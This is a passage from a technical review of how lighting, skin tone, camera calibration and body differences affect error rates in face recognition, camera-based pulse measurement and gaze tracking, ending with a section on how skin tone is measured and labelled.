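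Most importantly, the size of the effect depended on the camera system. It was larger in systems with low overall accuracy and almost negligible in the most accurate one. The matcher was always the same, so it cannot explain that variation. It also cannot have had much inherent difficulty recognising dark-skinned people from good pictures, because the effect would then have remained in the best system too. However, every score compared two pictures of the same person, so the experiment did not test false matches.

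The same laboratory later repeated the analysis on 148 combinations of camera and matcher, using 422 volunteers in 2019 and 560 in 2020. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) report that face lightness improved the statistical model for 61% of the combinations. Race did so for only 6%, and only in models that also included lightness. Camera makers can address the effect of lightness, since it interacts with the lighting and the sensor. Men had higher scores than women in 46% of the models, but that share fell by more than half when the reference picture was taken the same day, which suggests that changes in appearance over time were partly responsible for the gender difference.

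A lower score does no harm if it is still above the threshold. In one DHS trial that Vemury and Sirotin describe, the top systems identified more than 98% of people in every skin tone group. The median system missed the trial's target for people with darker skin, and in the worst system identification rates differed by 10% between groups. Dark-skinned volunteers were also more likely to end up without a usable picture.

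Vemury and Sirotin add that scores varied with skin tone among volunteers who identified as Black but not among those who identified as white. Underexposure would produce this pattern, because a small loss of light matters most where there is already little light. The pattern doesn't prove that underexposure is the cause, since people with different skin tones within one group may also differ in other ways. But the researchers also found that commercial systems often over- or underexposed faces and got skin colour wrong.

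### Pairs of badly exposed photographs

While Cook and colleagues studied pictures of the same person, *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) examines how bad exposure affects pictures of two different people. The researchers used MORPH, a collection of mugshots with consistent indoor lighting and a plain grey background. The version they used has 127,319 images of Black and white men and women.

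Brightness here is the average grey level of the skin on a face, from 0 to 255. Software first marks the skin and leaves out the eyes, eyebrows, nose and everything below the nose, so that make-up, shiny spots and beards do not distort the result. The average was 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. The spread was about a third wider among Black people than among white people.

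The researchers called the darkest 5% of all images strongly underexposed, the brightest 5% strongly overexposed and the middle 70% medium. Nearly all the strongly underexposed images were of Black people, and nearly all the strongly overexposed ones were of white people. The researchers set one match threshold for everybody, at which about 10 in 100,000 comparisons between different white men gave a false match. The table shows false matches per 100,000 comparisons when both images had medium brightness and when both were at the group's more common extreme, which was underexposed for Black people and overexposed for white people.

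| Group and type of extreme | ArcFace, medium | ArcFace, extreme | Commercial matcher, medium | Commercial matcher, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men, overexposed | 10 | 26 | 10 | 17 |
| White women, overexposed | 36 | 101 | 53 | 92 |
| Black men, underexposed | 37 | 46 | 3 | 5 |
| Black women, underexposed | 327 | 519 | 26 | 29 |

Bad exposure raised the false match rate (FMR) in every row. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of information. The skin pixels of a face differed from that face's mean brightness by an average of about 35 grey levels in medium-exposure images and about 24 in strongly underexposed ones. When each face shows less variation, a matcher scores different faces as more similar. In one example, two well-exposed pictures of different people had a similarity score of 0.005, while two underexposed pictures of the same two people scored 0.339.

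When one picture was dark and the other bright, ArcFace's FMR for Black women instead fell to 136 in 100,000. The matcher apparently treats a difference in brightness as a difference between people. That prevents some false matches, but it also lowers the similarity score when both pictures show the same person, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) rises.

Exposure cannot account for most of the gap between groups. In pictures with medium exposure, ArcFace's false match rate (FMR) was 34 times as high for Black women as for white men, whereas going from medium to extreme exposure always increased a group's FMR less than threefold. The medium range is wide, and Black people's faces tend to lie in its darker part, so the groups' pictures still differ in brightness. But even badly overexposed pictures of white men produced far fewer false matches than medium pictures of Black women. The choice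 of matcher made a larger difference than exposure. With the commercial matcher, the factor of 34 fell to 2.7, and Black men had a lower FMR than white men.

Wu and colleagues found that face matchers told people apart best when face brightness was between about 160 and 205. About 60% of the pictures of white people fell in that range, compared with 28% of those of Black women and 24% of those of Black men. A simple tone curve would give the illustrative faces, which reflect 40% and 8% of the light, grey levels of about 168 and 81. The researchers therefore propose adjusting the light for each person until the face reaches the target range. A passport office or police station could do this because it controls the lamps and the person is sitting still.

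Giving every face the same brightness makes a dark-skinned person look lighter in the photograph than in life. This conflicts with the passport photo standard quoted by Wu and colleagues, which calls for brightness and contrast that "show skin tones naturally". An office could avoid the conflict by storing one picture for the matcher and printing another.

In January 2025, members of the same research groups studied pairs of pictures of the same person. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) used 33,470 such pairs of white women and 82,572 of Black women from MORPH. On these pairs, white women were at a disadvantage, with an average score of 0.72 against 0.76 for Black women, a gap of about half a standard deviation.

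Overexposure explains part of it. Among white women's pictures whose skin pixels cluster around a single brightness, 40% had at least a quarter of those pixels close to pure white. The researchers then selected pairs in three ways to see whether better-matched lighting would bring the groups together:

- Taking only pairs whose two pictures were almost equally bright, with the same brightness differences in both groups, reduced the gap by 47%.
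- Leaving out pictures with a single brightness peak, and requiring at least one with several peaks in each pair, reduced it by 58%.
- Matching each well-lit pair of white women's pictures with a similarly lit pair of Black women's pictures reduced it by 31%.

Each time, the gap narrowed while average scores rose for both groups. But these figures come from selected sets of 1,000 to 3,000 pairs per group, and nobody changed the lighting. Two equally bright mugshots may also be more likely to come from dates close together, when the woman looked much the same. Photographing the same people under different lamps would give stronger evidence.

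Among women in these mugshots, the disadvantage is the reverse of the one Cook and colleagues found. Light skin loses detail to clipping in strongly lit mugshots, while dark skin is more often underexposed in quick checkpoint pictures. Which group has more false non-matches can therefore depend on how the pictures were taken.

### Two causes of error

Much of this evidence fits the earlier distinction between false non-matches, which poor photography makes more common, and false matches, which occur even in excellent pictures. NIST attributes false matches primarily to anatomical similarity between faces. The clearest support comes from the high-quality application photographs in the 2019 study by Grother and colleagues. False non-matches were so rare in those photographs that differences between groups were barely measurable, but false match rates differed greatly between groups on the same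 kind of picture.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. To reduce false non-matches, Grother and colleagues suggest better compliance with photo standards and cameras that detect a face and adjust to it. To reduce false matches, they suggest measures including more diverse training data and algorithms that can find finer differences between faces, even those of twins. A border agency that installs better lighting should therefore expect the gate to wrongly reject fewer travellers, but to confuse two women from the same region about as often as before.

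*Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) adds that false matches and false non-matches both depend on where a group's scores lie relative to the threshold. In the mugshots it examines, Black people's scores were higher than white people's, both for pairs of different people and for pairs of the same person. With one threshold for everyone, Black people had more false matches but fewer false non-matches. One matcher separated the two kinds of pair about equally well in both groups, with averages 6.69 standard deviations apart for Black people and 6.59 for white people. The problem with that matcher was mainly that Black people's scores were higher overall.

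NIST's distinction has exceptions. Wu and colleagues found that bad exposure raises false matches, and in a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) shows that other defects can too. A face of only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score with a stranger's, and false matches also become more common as the head turns away from the camera. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of pose, light, sharpness and resolution within which face recognition should work. The distinction holds fairly well inside this envelope, but a still from a doorbell camera at night may be outside it, where poor photography can cause both kinds of error.

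### Whether dark skin itself causes false matches

Black people have more false matches than white people in many tests. The two groups differ on average in facial shape and hairstyle as well as skin tone, so this gap alone doesn't show that darker skin causes false matches, although newspapers have often concluded that it does. The experiment on Black men's mugshots described earlier, by K. S. Krishnapriya and colleagues, avoided much of this confounding and found that the pairs most at risk of a false match did not have darker skin.

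According to a 2023 review by Pangelinan and colleagues, three people rated the skin in each picture from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), using example photographs as a guide. At least two of them agreed on 93% to 96% of the images. For both ArcFace and an older matcher, V was the most common rating in the high-scoring pairs and in the ordinary ones, followed by IV, VI and III.

Lighting could have distorted the ratings, since overexposure can make a dark-skinned man look much lighter. In a second experiment, the researchers corrected the colours using the grey background, brought in six raters and added an automatic measurement. The result was the same. (How to measure skin tone from a photograph is a subject in itself.)

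*Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) reports that high-scoring pairs more often showed two men with the same skin tone rating. A matcher seems to use skin tone as one feature among many, so two people who share a tone, whether dark or medium, score as more alike.

This is fairly good evidence against the simple claim that darker skin means more false matches. But the sample included no women, and the method would miss a small effect. For example, Wu and colleagues found that ArcFace's false match rate for Black men was 24% higher when both pictures were strongly underexposed. An increase of that size would hardly change the mix of ratings, but it is also small compared with the fourfold gap between Black and white men in the same data.

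Together, the DHS trials and the experiment separate skin tone's effect on false non-matches from its effect on false matches among Black people. Black volunteers with darker skin got lower scores when a system compared two pictures of the same person, which put them at greater risk of a false non-match. Among Black men in mugshots, darker skin did not noticeably raise the risk of a false match.

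### Measuring a pulse by camera

In face matching, better light can remove much of the disadvantage of dark skin. The disadvantage is harder to remove when measuring a person's pulse by video, because melanin hides the colour changes used to detect the pulse. The amount of blood in the skin rises and falls with each heartbeat, which changes the face's colour too slightly to see. The signal is clearest in green light with a wavelength of about 570 nanometres, which haemoglobin absorbs strongly. Software averages the colour over many skin pixels, tracks it for several seconds and looks for a regular rhythm.

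The light that carries the pulse signal passes through melanin twice, once on its way into the skin and once on its way out. Other light reflects off the skin's surface and carries no pulse signal. If this surface reflection is 4% of the incoming light for everyone, the two illustrative faces return 36% and 4% of the incoming light from inside the skin. The pulse signal is then nine times weaker in the darker face, although the face is only five times darker overall. Photon noise is 2.2 times lower in the darker face, so its signal-to-noise ratio is about four times lower. Stronger light improves the signal-to-noise ratio for both people but leaves this fourfold difference unchanged.

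In *Diverse R-PPG*, Chari, Kabra and colleagues (2020) filmed 54 people with smartphones under several kinds of lighting and tested three ways of processing the videos. All three started from the same published method for extracting the pulse from colour changes. The table gives the average error in beats per minute.

| Processing method | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over the face | 3.94 | 4.14 | 6.20 |
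| More weight for areas with a clear signal | 3.86 | 4.45 | 7.24 |
| Chari and colleagues' method, based on camera noise | 3.74 | 3.83 | 5.65 |

Apart from a trained face detector, these methods use fixed rules to combine colours and areas of the face. A shortage of dark-skinned people in a training set is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although the inventors of the rules may have tested them mostly on light skin. The second method slightly improved the results for light skin and made them worse for everyone else, so a developer who tested it only on light-skinned people would have thought it an improvement. The third reduced the difference between dark and light skin from 2.3 to 1.9 beats per minute, so understanding the noise helped, but most of the gap remained.

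In *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life*, Liao, Di Achille and colleagues at Google (2025) describe a model that estimates heart rate from an eight-second video of the user's face, taken when the phone is unlocked. They developed it on 225,773 videos of 495 people and tested it on 205 others. To vary the data, they recruited extra people with the darkest skin, who made up 22% of participants in the laboratory training data and 38% in the everyday-life training data.

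The model gives a heart rate only when its confidence is high enough. In everyday use, it gave one for 58% of videos of people in the lightest of three skin tone groups, 45% in the middle group and 25% in the darkest. The average errors of these readings were 5.0%, 5.1% and 7.8%, respectively. Liao and colleagues call the system equitable because every group's error was below their 10% limit and the differences between groups were below a preset limit. But the error for the darkest group covers only the quarter of videos in which the signal was clear enough, so it understates how unequally the system performs across groups.

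Liao and colleagues still found a large gap even though dark-skinned people were well represented in their training data. This fits the physics and suggests that collecting more videos of the same kind may not be enough. The varied data may still have helped, but they did not train a model without it for comparison. Differences in phones or rooms may also have contributed to the gap. In the laboratory, the error for the darkest-skinned group was highest under incandescent bulbs, which give off relatively little green light.

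This product can tolerate a low success rate because it has many videos to work with. Participants recorded about 230 a day on average, so a success rate of 25% would give nearly 60 readings, and the system needs 20 to work out a daily resting heart rate. A low success rate is a bigger problem for a doctor who wants a single reading during a video call.

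## How camera calibration, camera position and the user's body affect predictions

The lens and the camera's position determine where a fingertip or an eye appears in the image. To measure where a hand is or where somebody is looking, software has to work backwards from pixels to positions in space. That requires information about the camera, and usually about the user's body, that the image alone does not contain.

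### From a point in space to a pixel

The simplest model of a camera is a box with a pinhole. Light from a point travels in a straight line through the hole and hits the sensor behind it. If the point is a distance $Z$ in front of the camera and $X$ to the side, its image lands at a distance $x$ from the centre of the picture:

$$x = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

The focal length $f$ sets how much the camera magnifies. Engineers express it in pixels, so that $x$ comes out in pixels too.

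Suppose a hand 8 cm wide is 60 cm from a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels. Its image is 1,200 × 8 / 60 = 160 pixels wide. A hand tracker can calculate the distance as $Z = fX/x$, where $f$ is the focal length, $X$ is the hand's real width and $x$ is its width in the image. But if its developers set the focal length to 1,000 pixels, the result is 1,000 × 8 / 160 = 50 cm, which is 10 cm too close. The hand's sideways position is still correct, because the tracker calculates it as $X = xZ/f$, where $X$ and $x$ are now positions instead of widths, and its values for $Z$ and $f$ are too small by the same factor. Pointing left and right would therefore work, but reaching for a virtual object would fail, which could make the fault hard to trace.

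Body size causes the same kind of error. With the correct focal length, a hand 7 cm wide at 60 cm has an image 140 pixels wide. A tracker that assumes every hand is 8 cm wide would place it at 69 cm, because a small hand and a larger one further away can look the same size in a single picture. If the developers took their standard width from adult men, the error would mostly affect women and children.

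The camera's intrinsic parameters are its focal length, image centre and lens distortion, which bends straight lines, especially near the edge of wide-angle pictures. A common correction formula multiplies a point's distance from the centre by $1 + k_1 r^2$, where $r$ is that distance divided by the focal length and $k_1$ is a constant for the lens. With a $k_1$ of −0.1 and a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a point that should appear 600 pixels from the centre appears 15 pixels too close to it, while a point at 120 pixels shifts by only about 0.1 pixels. Leaving out the correction therefore causes larger errors for a user near the edge of the picture than for one in the middle. Developers usually measure these parameters by photographing a checkerboard of known size from several angles.

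Extrinsic parameters describe where the camera is and which way it points. For a gaze tracker, they consist of a rotation $R$ and a shift $T$ that convert a position relative to the camera into a position relative to the screen, $p_s = Rp_c + T$. The 3D method in *SeetaPsych v1.0* estimates the eye's position and gaze direction, then extends a line from the eye in that direction until it meets the screen. Researchers can measure $R$ and $T$ using a mirror, since a webcam cannot photograph the screen it sits on. If a user clips the webcam 5 cm to the left of where the software expects it, every predicted gaze point will be shifted by 5 cm, however accurate the model is.

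In *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) tested their company's tracker, Chiasm, on 505 people using their own computers. Each participant first calibrated it by looking at nine points. The mean error was 2.29 cm on laptop screens, where the camera's position is standard, and 2.87 cm on external monitors. Camera position may explain some of that difference, but external monitors also tend to be larger.

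### Height, posture and the shape of the eye

A camera fixed to a wall or dashboard photographs each user from a different angle. For example, a ticket machine might have a camera 150 cm above the floor and customers 60 cm away. The camera would view a tall customer whose eyes are at 175 cm from 23° below, and a wheelchair user whose eyes are at 120 cm from 27° above. For a model trained on people sitting level with a webcam, both angles are a distribution shift, even if the customers' faces closely resemble those in the training data.

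Ranjan, De Mello and Kautz (2018), in *Light-weight Head Pose Invariant Gaze Tracking*, studied the effect of head angle using a million computer-generated eye images based on scans of ten heads. Turning the head changes how much of the iris is visible and what surrounds it, even if the gaze direction relative to the camera stays the same. It also changes which gaze directions are likely, because people's eyes mostly point roughly where their heads do. A network that received only the eye image had an average error of 5.76° on heads absent from the training data. Adding the head angle as an input reduced the error to 3.91°.

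Head angle seems to matter most when the setup changes. In *Driver Gaze Target Identification*, adding it to a model trained on the ETH-XGaze laboratory dataset reduced its error by 0.39° on that dataset, but by 2.17° on laptop pictures from MPIIFaceGaze.

Tall users may have a further disadvantage because they look down at a low screen, and looking down lowers the eyelids over the iris. In robot experiments by Sezer and colleagues, people looked at three rows of points on a table. PureGaze, the most reliable model overall, had an average error of 6.9° for the farthest row and 15.0° for the closest row, which required the steepest downward gaze. After training on Gaze360, its error for the closest row was 26.9°. Every model in the study did badly on steeply downward gaze. Sezer and colleagues suggest adding a second camera, preferably below eye level.

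Posture matters in another way for people who move their eyes more than their heads. Sezer and colleagues had participants hold their heads still and look in other directions. With the MCGaze model, each extra degree between head and gaze direction added about one degree of error, as expected if the model's output mostly followed the head. Such a model would work badly for someone with a stiff neck. The error increased little or not at all for the two models trained on ETH-XGaze and for PureGaze trained on Gaze360, so both training data and model design seem to matter.

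Eyes also differ in ways that a camera cannot easily record. The visible pupil and cornea define the pupillary axis, but people aim a different line, the visual axis. It runs from the target to the fovea, the spot on the retina with the sharpest vision. *A review of angle kappa and multifocal intraocular lenses* defines angle kappa as the angle between these two axes. *Centration axis in refractive surgery* describes a survey of 442 people in Tehran by Hashemi and colleagues, in which angle kappa averaged 5.46° with a standard deviation of 1.33°.

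A model can learn the average offset from training data, but not how one user's eyes differ from it. At 60 cm from a screen, a difference of 1.33° moves the gaze point by 1.4 cm. Most of the variation is between individuals. The offset did not differ reliably between men and women and fell by only 0.015° per year of age, so balancing the training data by sex and age would not help much.

Angle kappa is probably only part of the reason gaze models work much better for some people than others. SeetaPsych's 3D model had a mean error of 7.75 cm across 58 new users but 2.29 cm for the user it predicted best. That difference is several times larger than ordinary variation in angle kappa would produce. SeetaPsych's developers also point to head pose, glasses and differences between training and test conditions.

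Belopolsky and Perdreau found that people wearing glasses had larger errors even after calibration, with a mean of 2.90 cm for the 42 who wore them and 2.36 cm for the rest. Errors were also larger for users whose eyes were less open, differing by about 1.6 cm between the two extremes in the sample. Eye shape could therefore contribute to the ethnic differences in gaze error that Akgül and colleagues measured. Region of residence had no reliable effect in the webcam study, but only 22 participants lived in Eastern or South-Eastern Asia, too few to rule out a modest effect.

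### Converting every picture to a standard camera

Developers can remove some of this variation by calculation instead of photographing people with every lens from every angle. Data normalisation turns each picture into approximately the one that a standard virtual camera would have taken. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Find the face and landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth.
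2. Fit a generic 3D model of a face to the landmarks. With the camera's intrinsic parameters, this gives the distance and rotation of the head.
3. Turn the virtual camera until it points straight at the centre of the face, and roll it until the head is upright.
4. Move the virtual camera to a standard distance. *ETH-XGaze* (2020) uses 300 mm.
5. Warp the picture to match this new view and crop it to a standard size.
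6. Rotate the gaze label by the same angle as the camera. When the model is in use, rotate its output back.

*Appearance-based Gaze Estimation With Deep Learning* (2021) gives the warp as

$$W = C_n\, S\, R\, C_r^{-1}$$

From right to left, $C_r^{-1}$ uses the real camera's intrinsic parameters to convert a pixel into a direction, $R$ rotates that direction, $S$ adjusts the distance, and $C_n$ converts the result into a pixel of the virtual camera.

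A wrong focal length also causes errors in the estimated gaze direction. If a face is 300 pixels from the centre of the picture and the true focal length is 1,200 pixels, the face is 14.0° off the camera's line of sight, but software set to 1,000 pixels calculates 16.7°. Even if the model correctly estimates the gaze relative to the line between face and camera, rotating its output back into the camera's coordinates adds an error of 2.7°.

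Early versions of the method also applied the distance adjustment $S$ to the gaze label. Adjusting a face's distance from 600 mm to 300 mm would then change a gaze angle of 20° to 36°. The review describes a later correction that only rotates the label, because changing the distance does not change the gaze direction.

Normalisation makes the model's task much simpler by reducing the ways head pose can vary. A head can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so its pose has six degrees of freedom. *MPIIGaze* (2017) explains that if the area around the eye were flat, turning and moving the virtual camera would remove all but two of them. Those two are the head's rotation up or down and left or right relative to the line of sight. According to *Evaluation of Appearance-Based Methods and Implications for Gaze-Based Applications* (2019), they remain whatever the camera's intrinsic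 parameters are. Warping the image cannot reveal the side of a nose or eyeball that was hidden from the real camera, so the model still needs training pictures from many angles.

*Learning to Personalize in Appearance-Based Gaze Tracking* (2018) treats differences in depth within the face as small compared with the distance to the camera, and states that some errors of rotation and scale remain. If the tip of the nose is 4 cm closer to the camera than the eyes, the difference is 4% of the distance at 1 m but 13% at 30 cm, where many people hold their phones. The generic face model also adds an error that depends on the user. If a child's head is 10% smaller than the model, the software places it 11% too far away.

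The calculation can also go wrong before the gaze model receives the image. *What Do You See in Vehicle?* (2024) reports that aligning the virtual camera with the head gives unstable results when a driver's head is turned far away, and recommends leaving out the roll. *MAGE* (2025) notes that accurate head pose and depth are hard to obtain from one ordinary camera, and uses only the camera's intrinsic parameters and a box around the face. *FlexGaze* also needs no more than these. These simpler methods have fewer steps that can fail, but they leave more variation for the model to learn.

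Normalisation is easy for a manufacturer that knows which camera is in its product. On a website, the focal length and even the screen size may be unknown, so users have to help. Belopolsky and Perdreau's participants, for instance, had to match a rectangle on the screen to a standard identity card so that the software could convert pixels to centimetres. Normalisation also does not correct for poor light, reflections on glasses or angle kappa.

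### Errors on unfamiliar datasets

Researchers can use gaze datasets to measure how much error remains after normalisation. According to *See Through the Noise* (2026), ETH-XGaze comes from high-resolution laboratory cameras, Gaze360 from a 360° camera in streets, and MPIIFaceGaze from laptop webcams. The driver-gaze researchers normalised all three, trained their model on each in turn and tested it on the others. The table gives the average error in degrees.

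| Training dataset | Tested on MPIIFaceGaze | Tested on ETH-XGaze | Tested on Gaze360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPIIFaceGaze | 4.06 | 23.85 | 24.15 |
| ETH-XGaze | 6.93 | 4.23 | 15.64 |
| Gaze360 | 7.53 | 12.42 | 10.52 |

Some datasets are harder than others, so the fairest comparisons are within a column. In every column, the lowest error came from training on the same dataset as the test. For example, training on ETH-XGaze gave a 71% higher error on laptop pictures than training on laptop pictures of other people. The 4.23° error for ETH-XGaze may be somewhat too low for unseen people, because the researchers describe an 8:1:1 split of that dataset but don't mention keeping all of a person's pictures in the same part.

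A model trained on a wide range of angles did fairly well on laptop users, but a model trained on laptop users was off by about 24° on the wider datasets. People in the laptop pictures look within about 20° of straight ahead, while gaze directions in ETH-XGaze extend to 120° on either side. The laptop dataset also has only 15 people, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the narrow range of angles from the effect of the small number of faces.

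Yang, Chen and Ren (2025), in *A Generalized Label Shift Perspective for Cross-Domain Gaze Estimation*, divide the change from one setup to another into two parts:

$$P(\text{image}, \text{gaze}) = P(\text{image} \mid \text{gaze}) \times P(\text{gaze})$$

$P(\text{image} \mid \text{gaze})$ changes between setups if faces, lighting or cameras differ, even when people look in the same direction. If people look in different directions, as drivers checking mirrors and office workers do, $P(\text{gaze})$ changes. Many methods for adapting a model to a new setup try to make its representations of images from the old and new setups similar. But if people look in different directions in the two setups, this can match images of people looking at a screen with images of people looking over their shoulders.

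Yang and colleagues instead estimate where people look in the new setup and give more weight to training images with similar gaze directions, then align the images for each direction. This reduced errors by 12% to 27% for four types of model. But the estimate comes from the model's own predictions, so it is least reliable when the model does badly. The method also requires images from the new setup, which a developer does not have for a customer's living room.

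Training on pictures from the right kind of camera does not always make predictions accurate. For the webcam toolbox *EyeTheia*, researchers compared a model trained on phone pictures from GazeCapture with one trained on laptop pictures from MPIIFaceGaze. Before calibration, their average errors on new laptop users were 23.9% and 24.1% of the screen's diagonal, respectively. Always predicting the middle of the screen would give an error of about 27% if the targets were spread evenly over a widescreen display, so neither model was of much use without calibration. The phone dataset has roughly a hundred times as many people, which may have made up for the mismatch in camera position.

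### More cameras, unlabelled photographs and personal calibration

One remedy is to film each volunteer with many cameras at once. ETH-XGaze used 18 views, which produced 18 labelled pictures each time a person looked at a known target. When Sezer and colleagues moved a camera around their participants, PureGaze had an average error of 11.1° after training on ETH-XGaze and 18.5° after training on Gaze360. The wide range of camera angles in ETH-XGaze is a plausible reason for the lower error, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

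Developers pay for the equipment and volunteers give their time, while customers do nothing extra. But more cameras cannot replace more people, because 18 pictures of one person still show only one pair of eyes. Even large datasets may not help with setups they leave out. Further training of FlexGaze on five datasets had mixed effects on three others. Including those three in training reduced errors substantially on two of them and less on the third, where the model already did well.

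Another remedy is to learn from ordinary face photographs without gaze measurements. In *OMNIGAZE*, Qu, Wei and colleagues (2025) gathered 1.4 million images from six public face datasets, including celebrity photographs, web pictures and computer-generated faces. They first trained a "teacher" model on labelled gaze data and used its predictions as provisional labels for the other images. They then trained a "student" model on both sets. Another model gave each provisional label a confidence score between 0 and 1. Training ignored labels with scores below 0.5 and gave higher-scoring labels more weight. Every ten rounds of training, the student replaced the teacher and produced new labels.

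The researchers tested three versions on datasets that had supplied no training images. The table gives the average error in degrees.

| Training data | MPIIFaceGaze | EyeDiap | RT-Gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 6.17 | 8.45 | 20.73 |
| With all provisional labels | 4.97 | 5.42 | 13.75 |
| With selected and weighted labels | 3.44 | 4.31 | 9.09 |

A model can improve by training on its own predictions, even when some are wrong. If the teacher's errors are partly random, they tend to cancel out over many images, while the student is trained on images of many more faces, rooms and cameras. The results are strong evidence that this variety helps, because the version with all provisional labels had no new measurements of gaze. The error of 3.44° on laptop pictures is lower than the 4.06° of the driver-gaze model trained on that dataset.

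Consistent errors do not cancel out, so if the teacher is always wrong in the same way about people with narrow eye openings, the student will learn that error from thousands of pictures. The confidence scores may miss this error, because the scoring model is trained to distinguish measured labels from provisional ones. The scoring model might also give low scores to good labels on faces unlike those in the labelled datasets, and so discard some of the variety the extra images were meant to add. Qu and colleagues report their main results as averages over whole datasets, which do not show whether either problem occurred.

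The method also had large errors in difficult setups. Its error was 10.8° on IVGaze, a dataset recorded inside cars, and further training on pictures from that dataset reduced it to 6.7°. Some labelled data from the intended setup is therefore still useful.

*GazeShift* (2026) learns from eye images without any gaze labels. After training on one dataset, Columbia Gaze, and calibration on another, MPIIGaze, it had an error of 8.00°, compared with 8.35° for a model trained with labels. Developers who use methods like these avoid the expense of measuring gaze but still pay for the computing. Many of the people in the photographs never agreed to help build an eye tracker.

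Calibration by each user can correct for things that a model can't learn from any general training set, including that person's angle kappa. The user looks at a few points on the screen, and the software adjusts its predictions to fit. In the driver-gaze study, nine people in a simulator each looked at 25 points for 2.5 seconds per point, which takes about a minute. A formula fitted to each person then converted gaze direction, head position and head angle into a point on the screen. On points left out of the fitting, the average error was 0.38°, or 6.6 mm at a distance of 1 m.

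Such accuracy is unlikely to last in everyday use, because each driver's measurements all came from a single session in which the seat, camera and posture stayed essentially the same. The study does not show whether the calibration would still work after a change of camera. In tests on real roads, the researchers fitted a new formula to each recording, using 30% of its frames.

Belopolsky and Perdreau's webcam study gives a better idea of calibration at home. The mean error was 2.39 cm immediately after calibration. It rose to 3.18 cm on a second test, in which the targets no longer pulsated and may have held people's attention less well, and to 3.77 cm after a three-minute game that encouraged participants to move their heads. For people with glasses, it was 4.95 cm.

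Calibration takes time, and users may have to repeat it whenever they move the screen or sit differently. About 9% of the webcam participants did not reach the required accuracy of 3 cm within three attempts. Calibration is hardest for people who cannot hold their gaze on a point, such as small children or people with nystagmus, a condition that makes the eyes move involuntarily. It is also impractical for a ticket machine, where each customer stays for only a minute, so the machine's developers would have to rely on varied training data and a camera that suits people of different heights.

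## How skin tone is measured and labelled

Developers need to know the skin tone of the people in their pictures to build a varied training set or compare error rates between groups. Few datasets record it, so someone usually has to estimate it from the photographs. These estimated labels are much less reliable than they appear in a table of results.

### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The Fitzpatrick scale was created in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disorders in white patients. It had four types until 1988, when types V and VI were added to cover people with darker skin. A patient or doctor picks the type based on how the skin reacts to sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns.

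Sensitivity to sun is only loosely related to skin colour. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, asked 345 volunteers to choose their own Fitzpatrick type, then measured the lightness of their faces with a colorimeter, a handheld instrument that lights a small patch of skin with its own lamps. The chosen type explained 48% of the variation in lightness, less than the 72% explained by whether a volunteer identified as Black or white. Within each of these groups, type and lightness were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.23.

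Most vision researchers who report Fitzpatrick types, or raters they hired, looked at photographs and picked one of six levels without asking anyone about sunburn. Howard and colleagues argue that such ratings are not Fitzpatrick types, a criticism that would also apply to the labels in *Gender Shades*.

The Monk Skin Tone scale, by the Harvard researcher Ellis Monk, has ten shades and describes only appearance. Raters compare a person with ten coloured spheres, shaded to show how each tone varies with the light. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues describe ten shades as a compromise in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023). A six-type scale groups too many darker tones together, while a 36-shade chart, such as the older von Luschan scale, is tiring to use and probably lowers agreement between raters.

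*Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) compared the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales using 1,747 volunteers, who rated their own skin and had it measured with a colorimeter. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, one Fitzpatrick step covered 14.7 units and one Monk step 7.4, making the Monk scale about twice as sensitive. However, the five lightest Monk shades were a poor match for the skin of the people who chose them, and Monk has not published how he selected the colours. A scale that Cook and colleagues built from 2,517 measured faces matched better. But Monk designed his scale to capture how people perceive skin tone, so a close match to an instrument is not the only test of it.

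### Computing skin tone from pixels

Software can calculate skin tone directly. It marks the skin in a picture, averages the pixels and converts the result into a colour space called CIELAB, where $L^*$ is lightness and $b^*$ runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The individual typology angle (ITA), in degrees, is then

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

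Lighter skin has a higher angle. For skin with $L^* = 65$ and $b^* = 18$, the fraction is 15/18 and the angle is about 40°. If the camera under-exposes the picture by about 1.2 stops and records $L^* = 45$, the fraction becomes −5/18 and the angle about −16°. By the usual cut-offs, the person's label changes from "intermediate" to "brown", skipping "tan", although the skin has not changed. Real under-exposure would also weaken the recorded colour, lowering $b^*$ to about 14 and the angle to about −20°.

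The formula is unreliable when $b^*$ is close to zero, as in bluish light or a black-and-white photograph. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* reproduces wrong labels from Diversity in Faces, an IBM dataset, including an angle of −85°. Because $L^*$ ranges from 0 to 100, such an angle requires a $b^*$ within about 4 units of zero. If $b^*$ turns negative, the sign of the angle flips, and dark skin is labelled as light.

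Howard and colleagues measured how much the computed lightness of a person's face varies between photographs. The pictures came from a single test facility with standard office lighting, but were taken with many cameras over several years. Each volunteer's lightest and darkest pictures differed by about 38 units, while the average difference between Black and white volunteers was only 13 units.

Colour correction can remove much of this variation if the picture contains something of known colour. The MORPH mugshots have a grey background that reflects 18% of the light, which Krishnapriya, Pangelinan and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments*, used as follows:

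1. Separate the person from the background.
2. Undo the tone curve, so that pixel values are proportional to the amount of light.
3. Average the red, green and blue values of the background.
4. Multiply each colour channel of the whole picture by 0.18 divided by its background average.
5. Apply the tone curve again.

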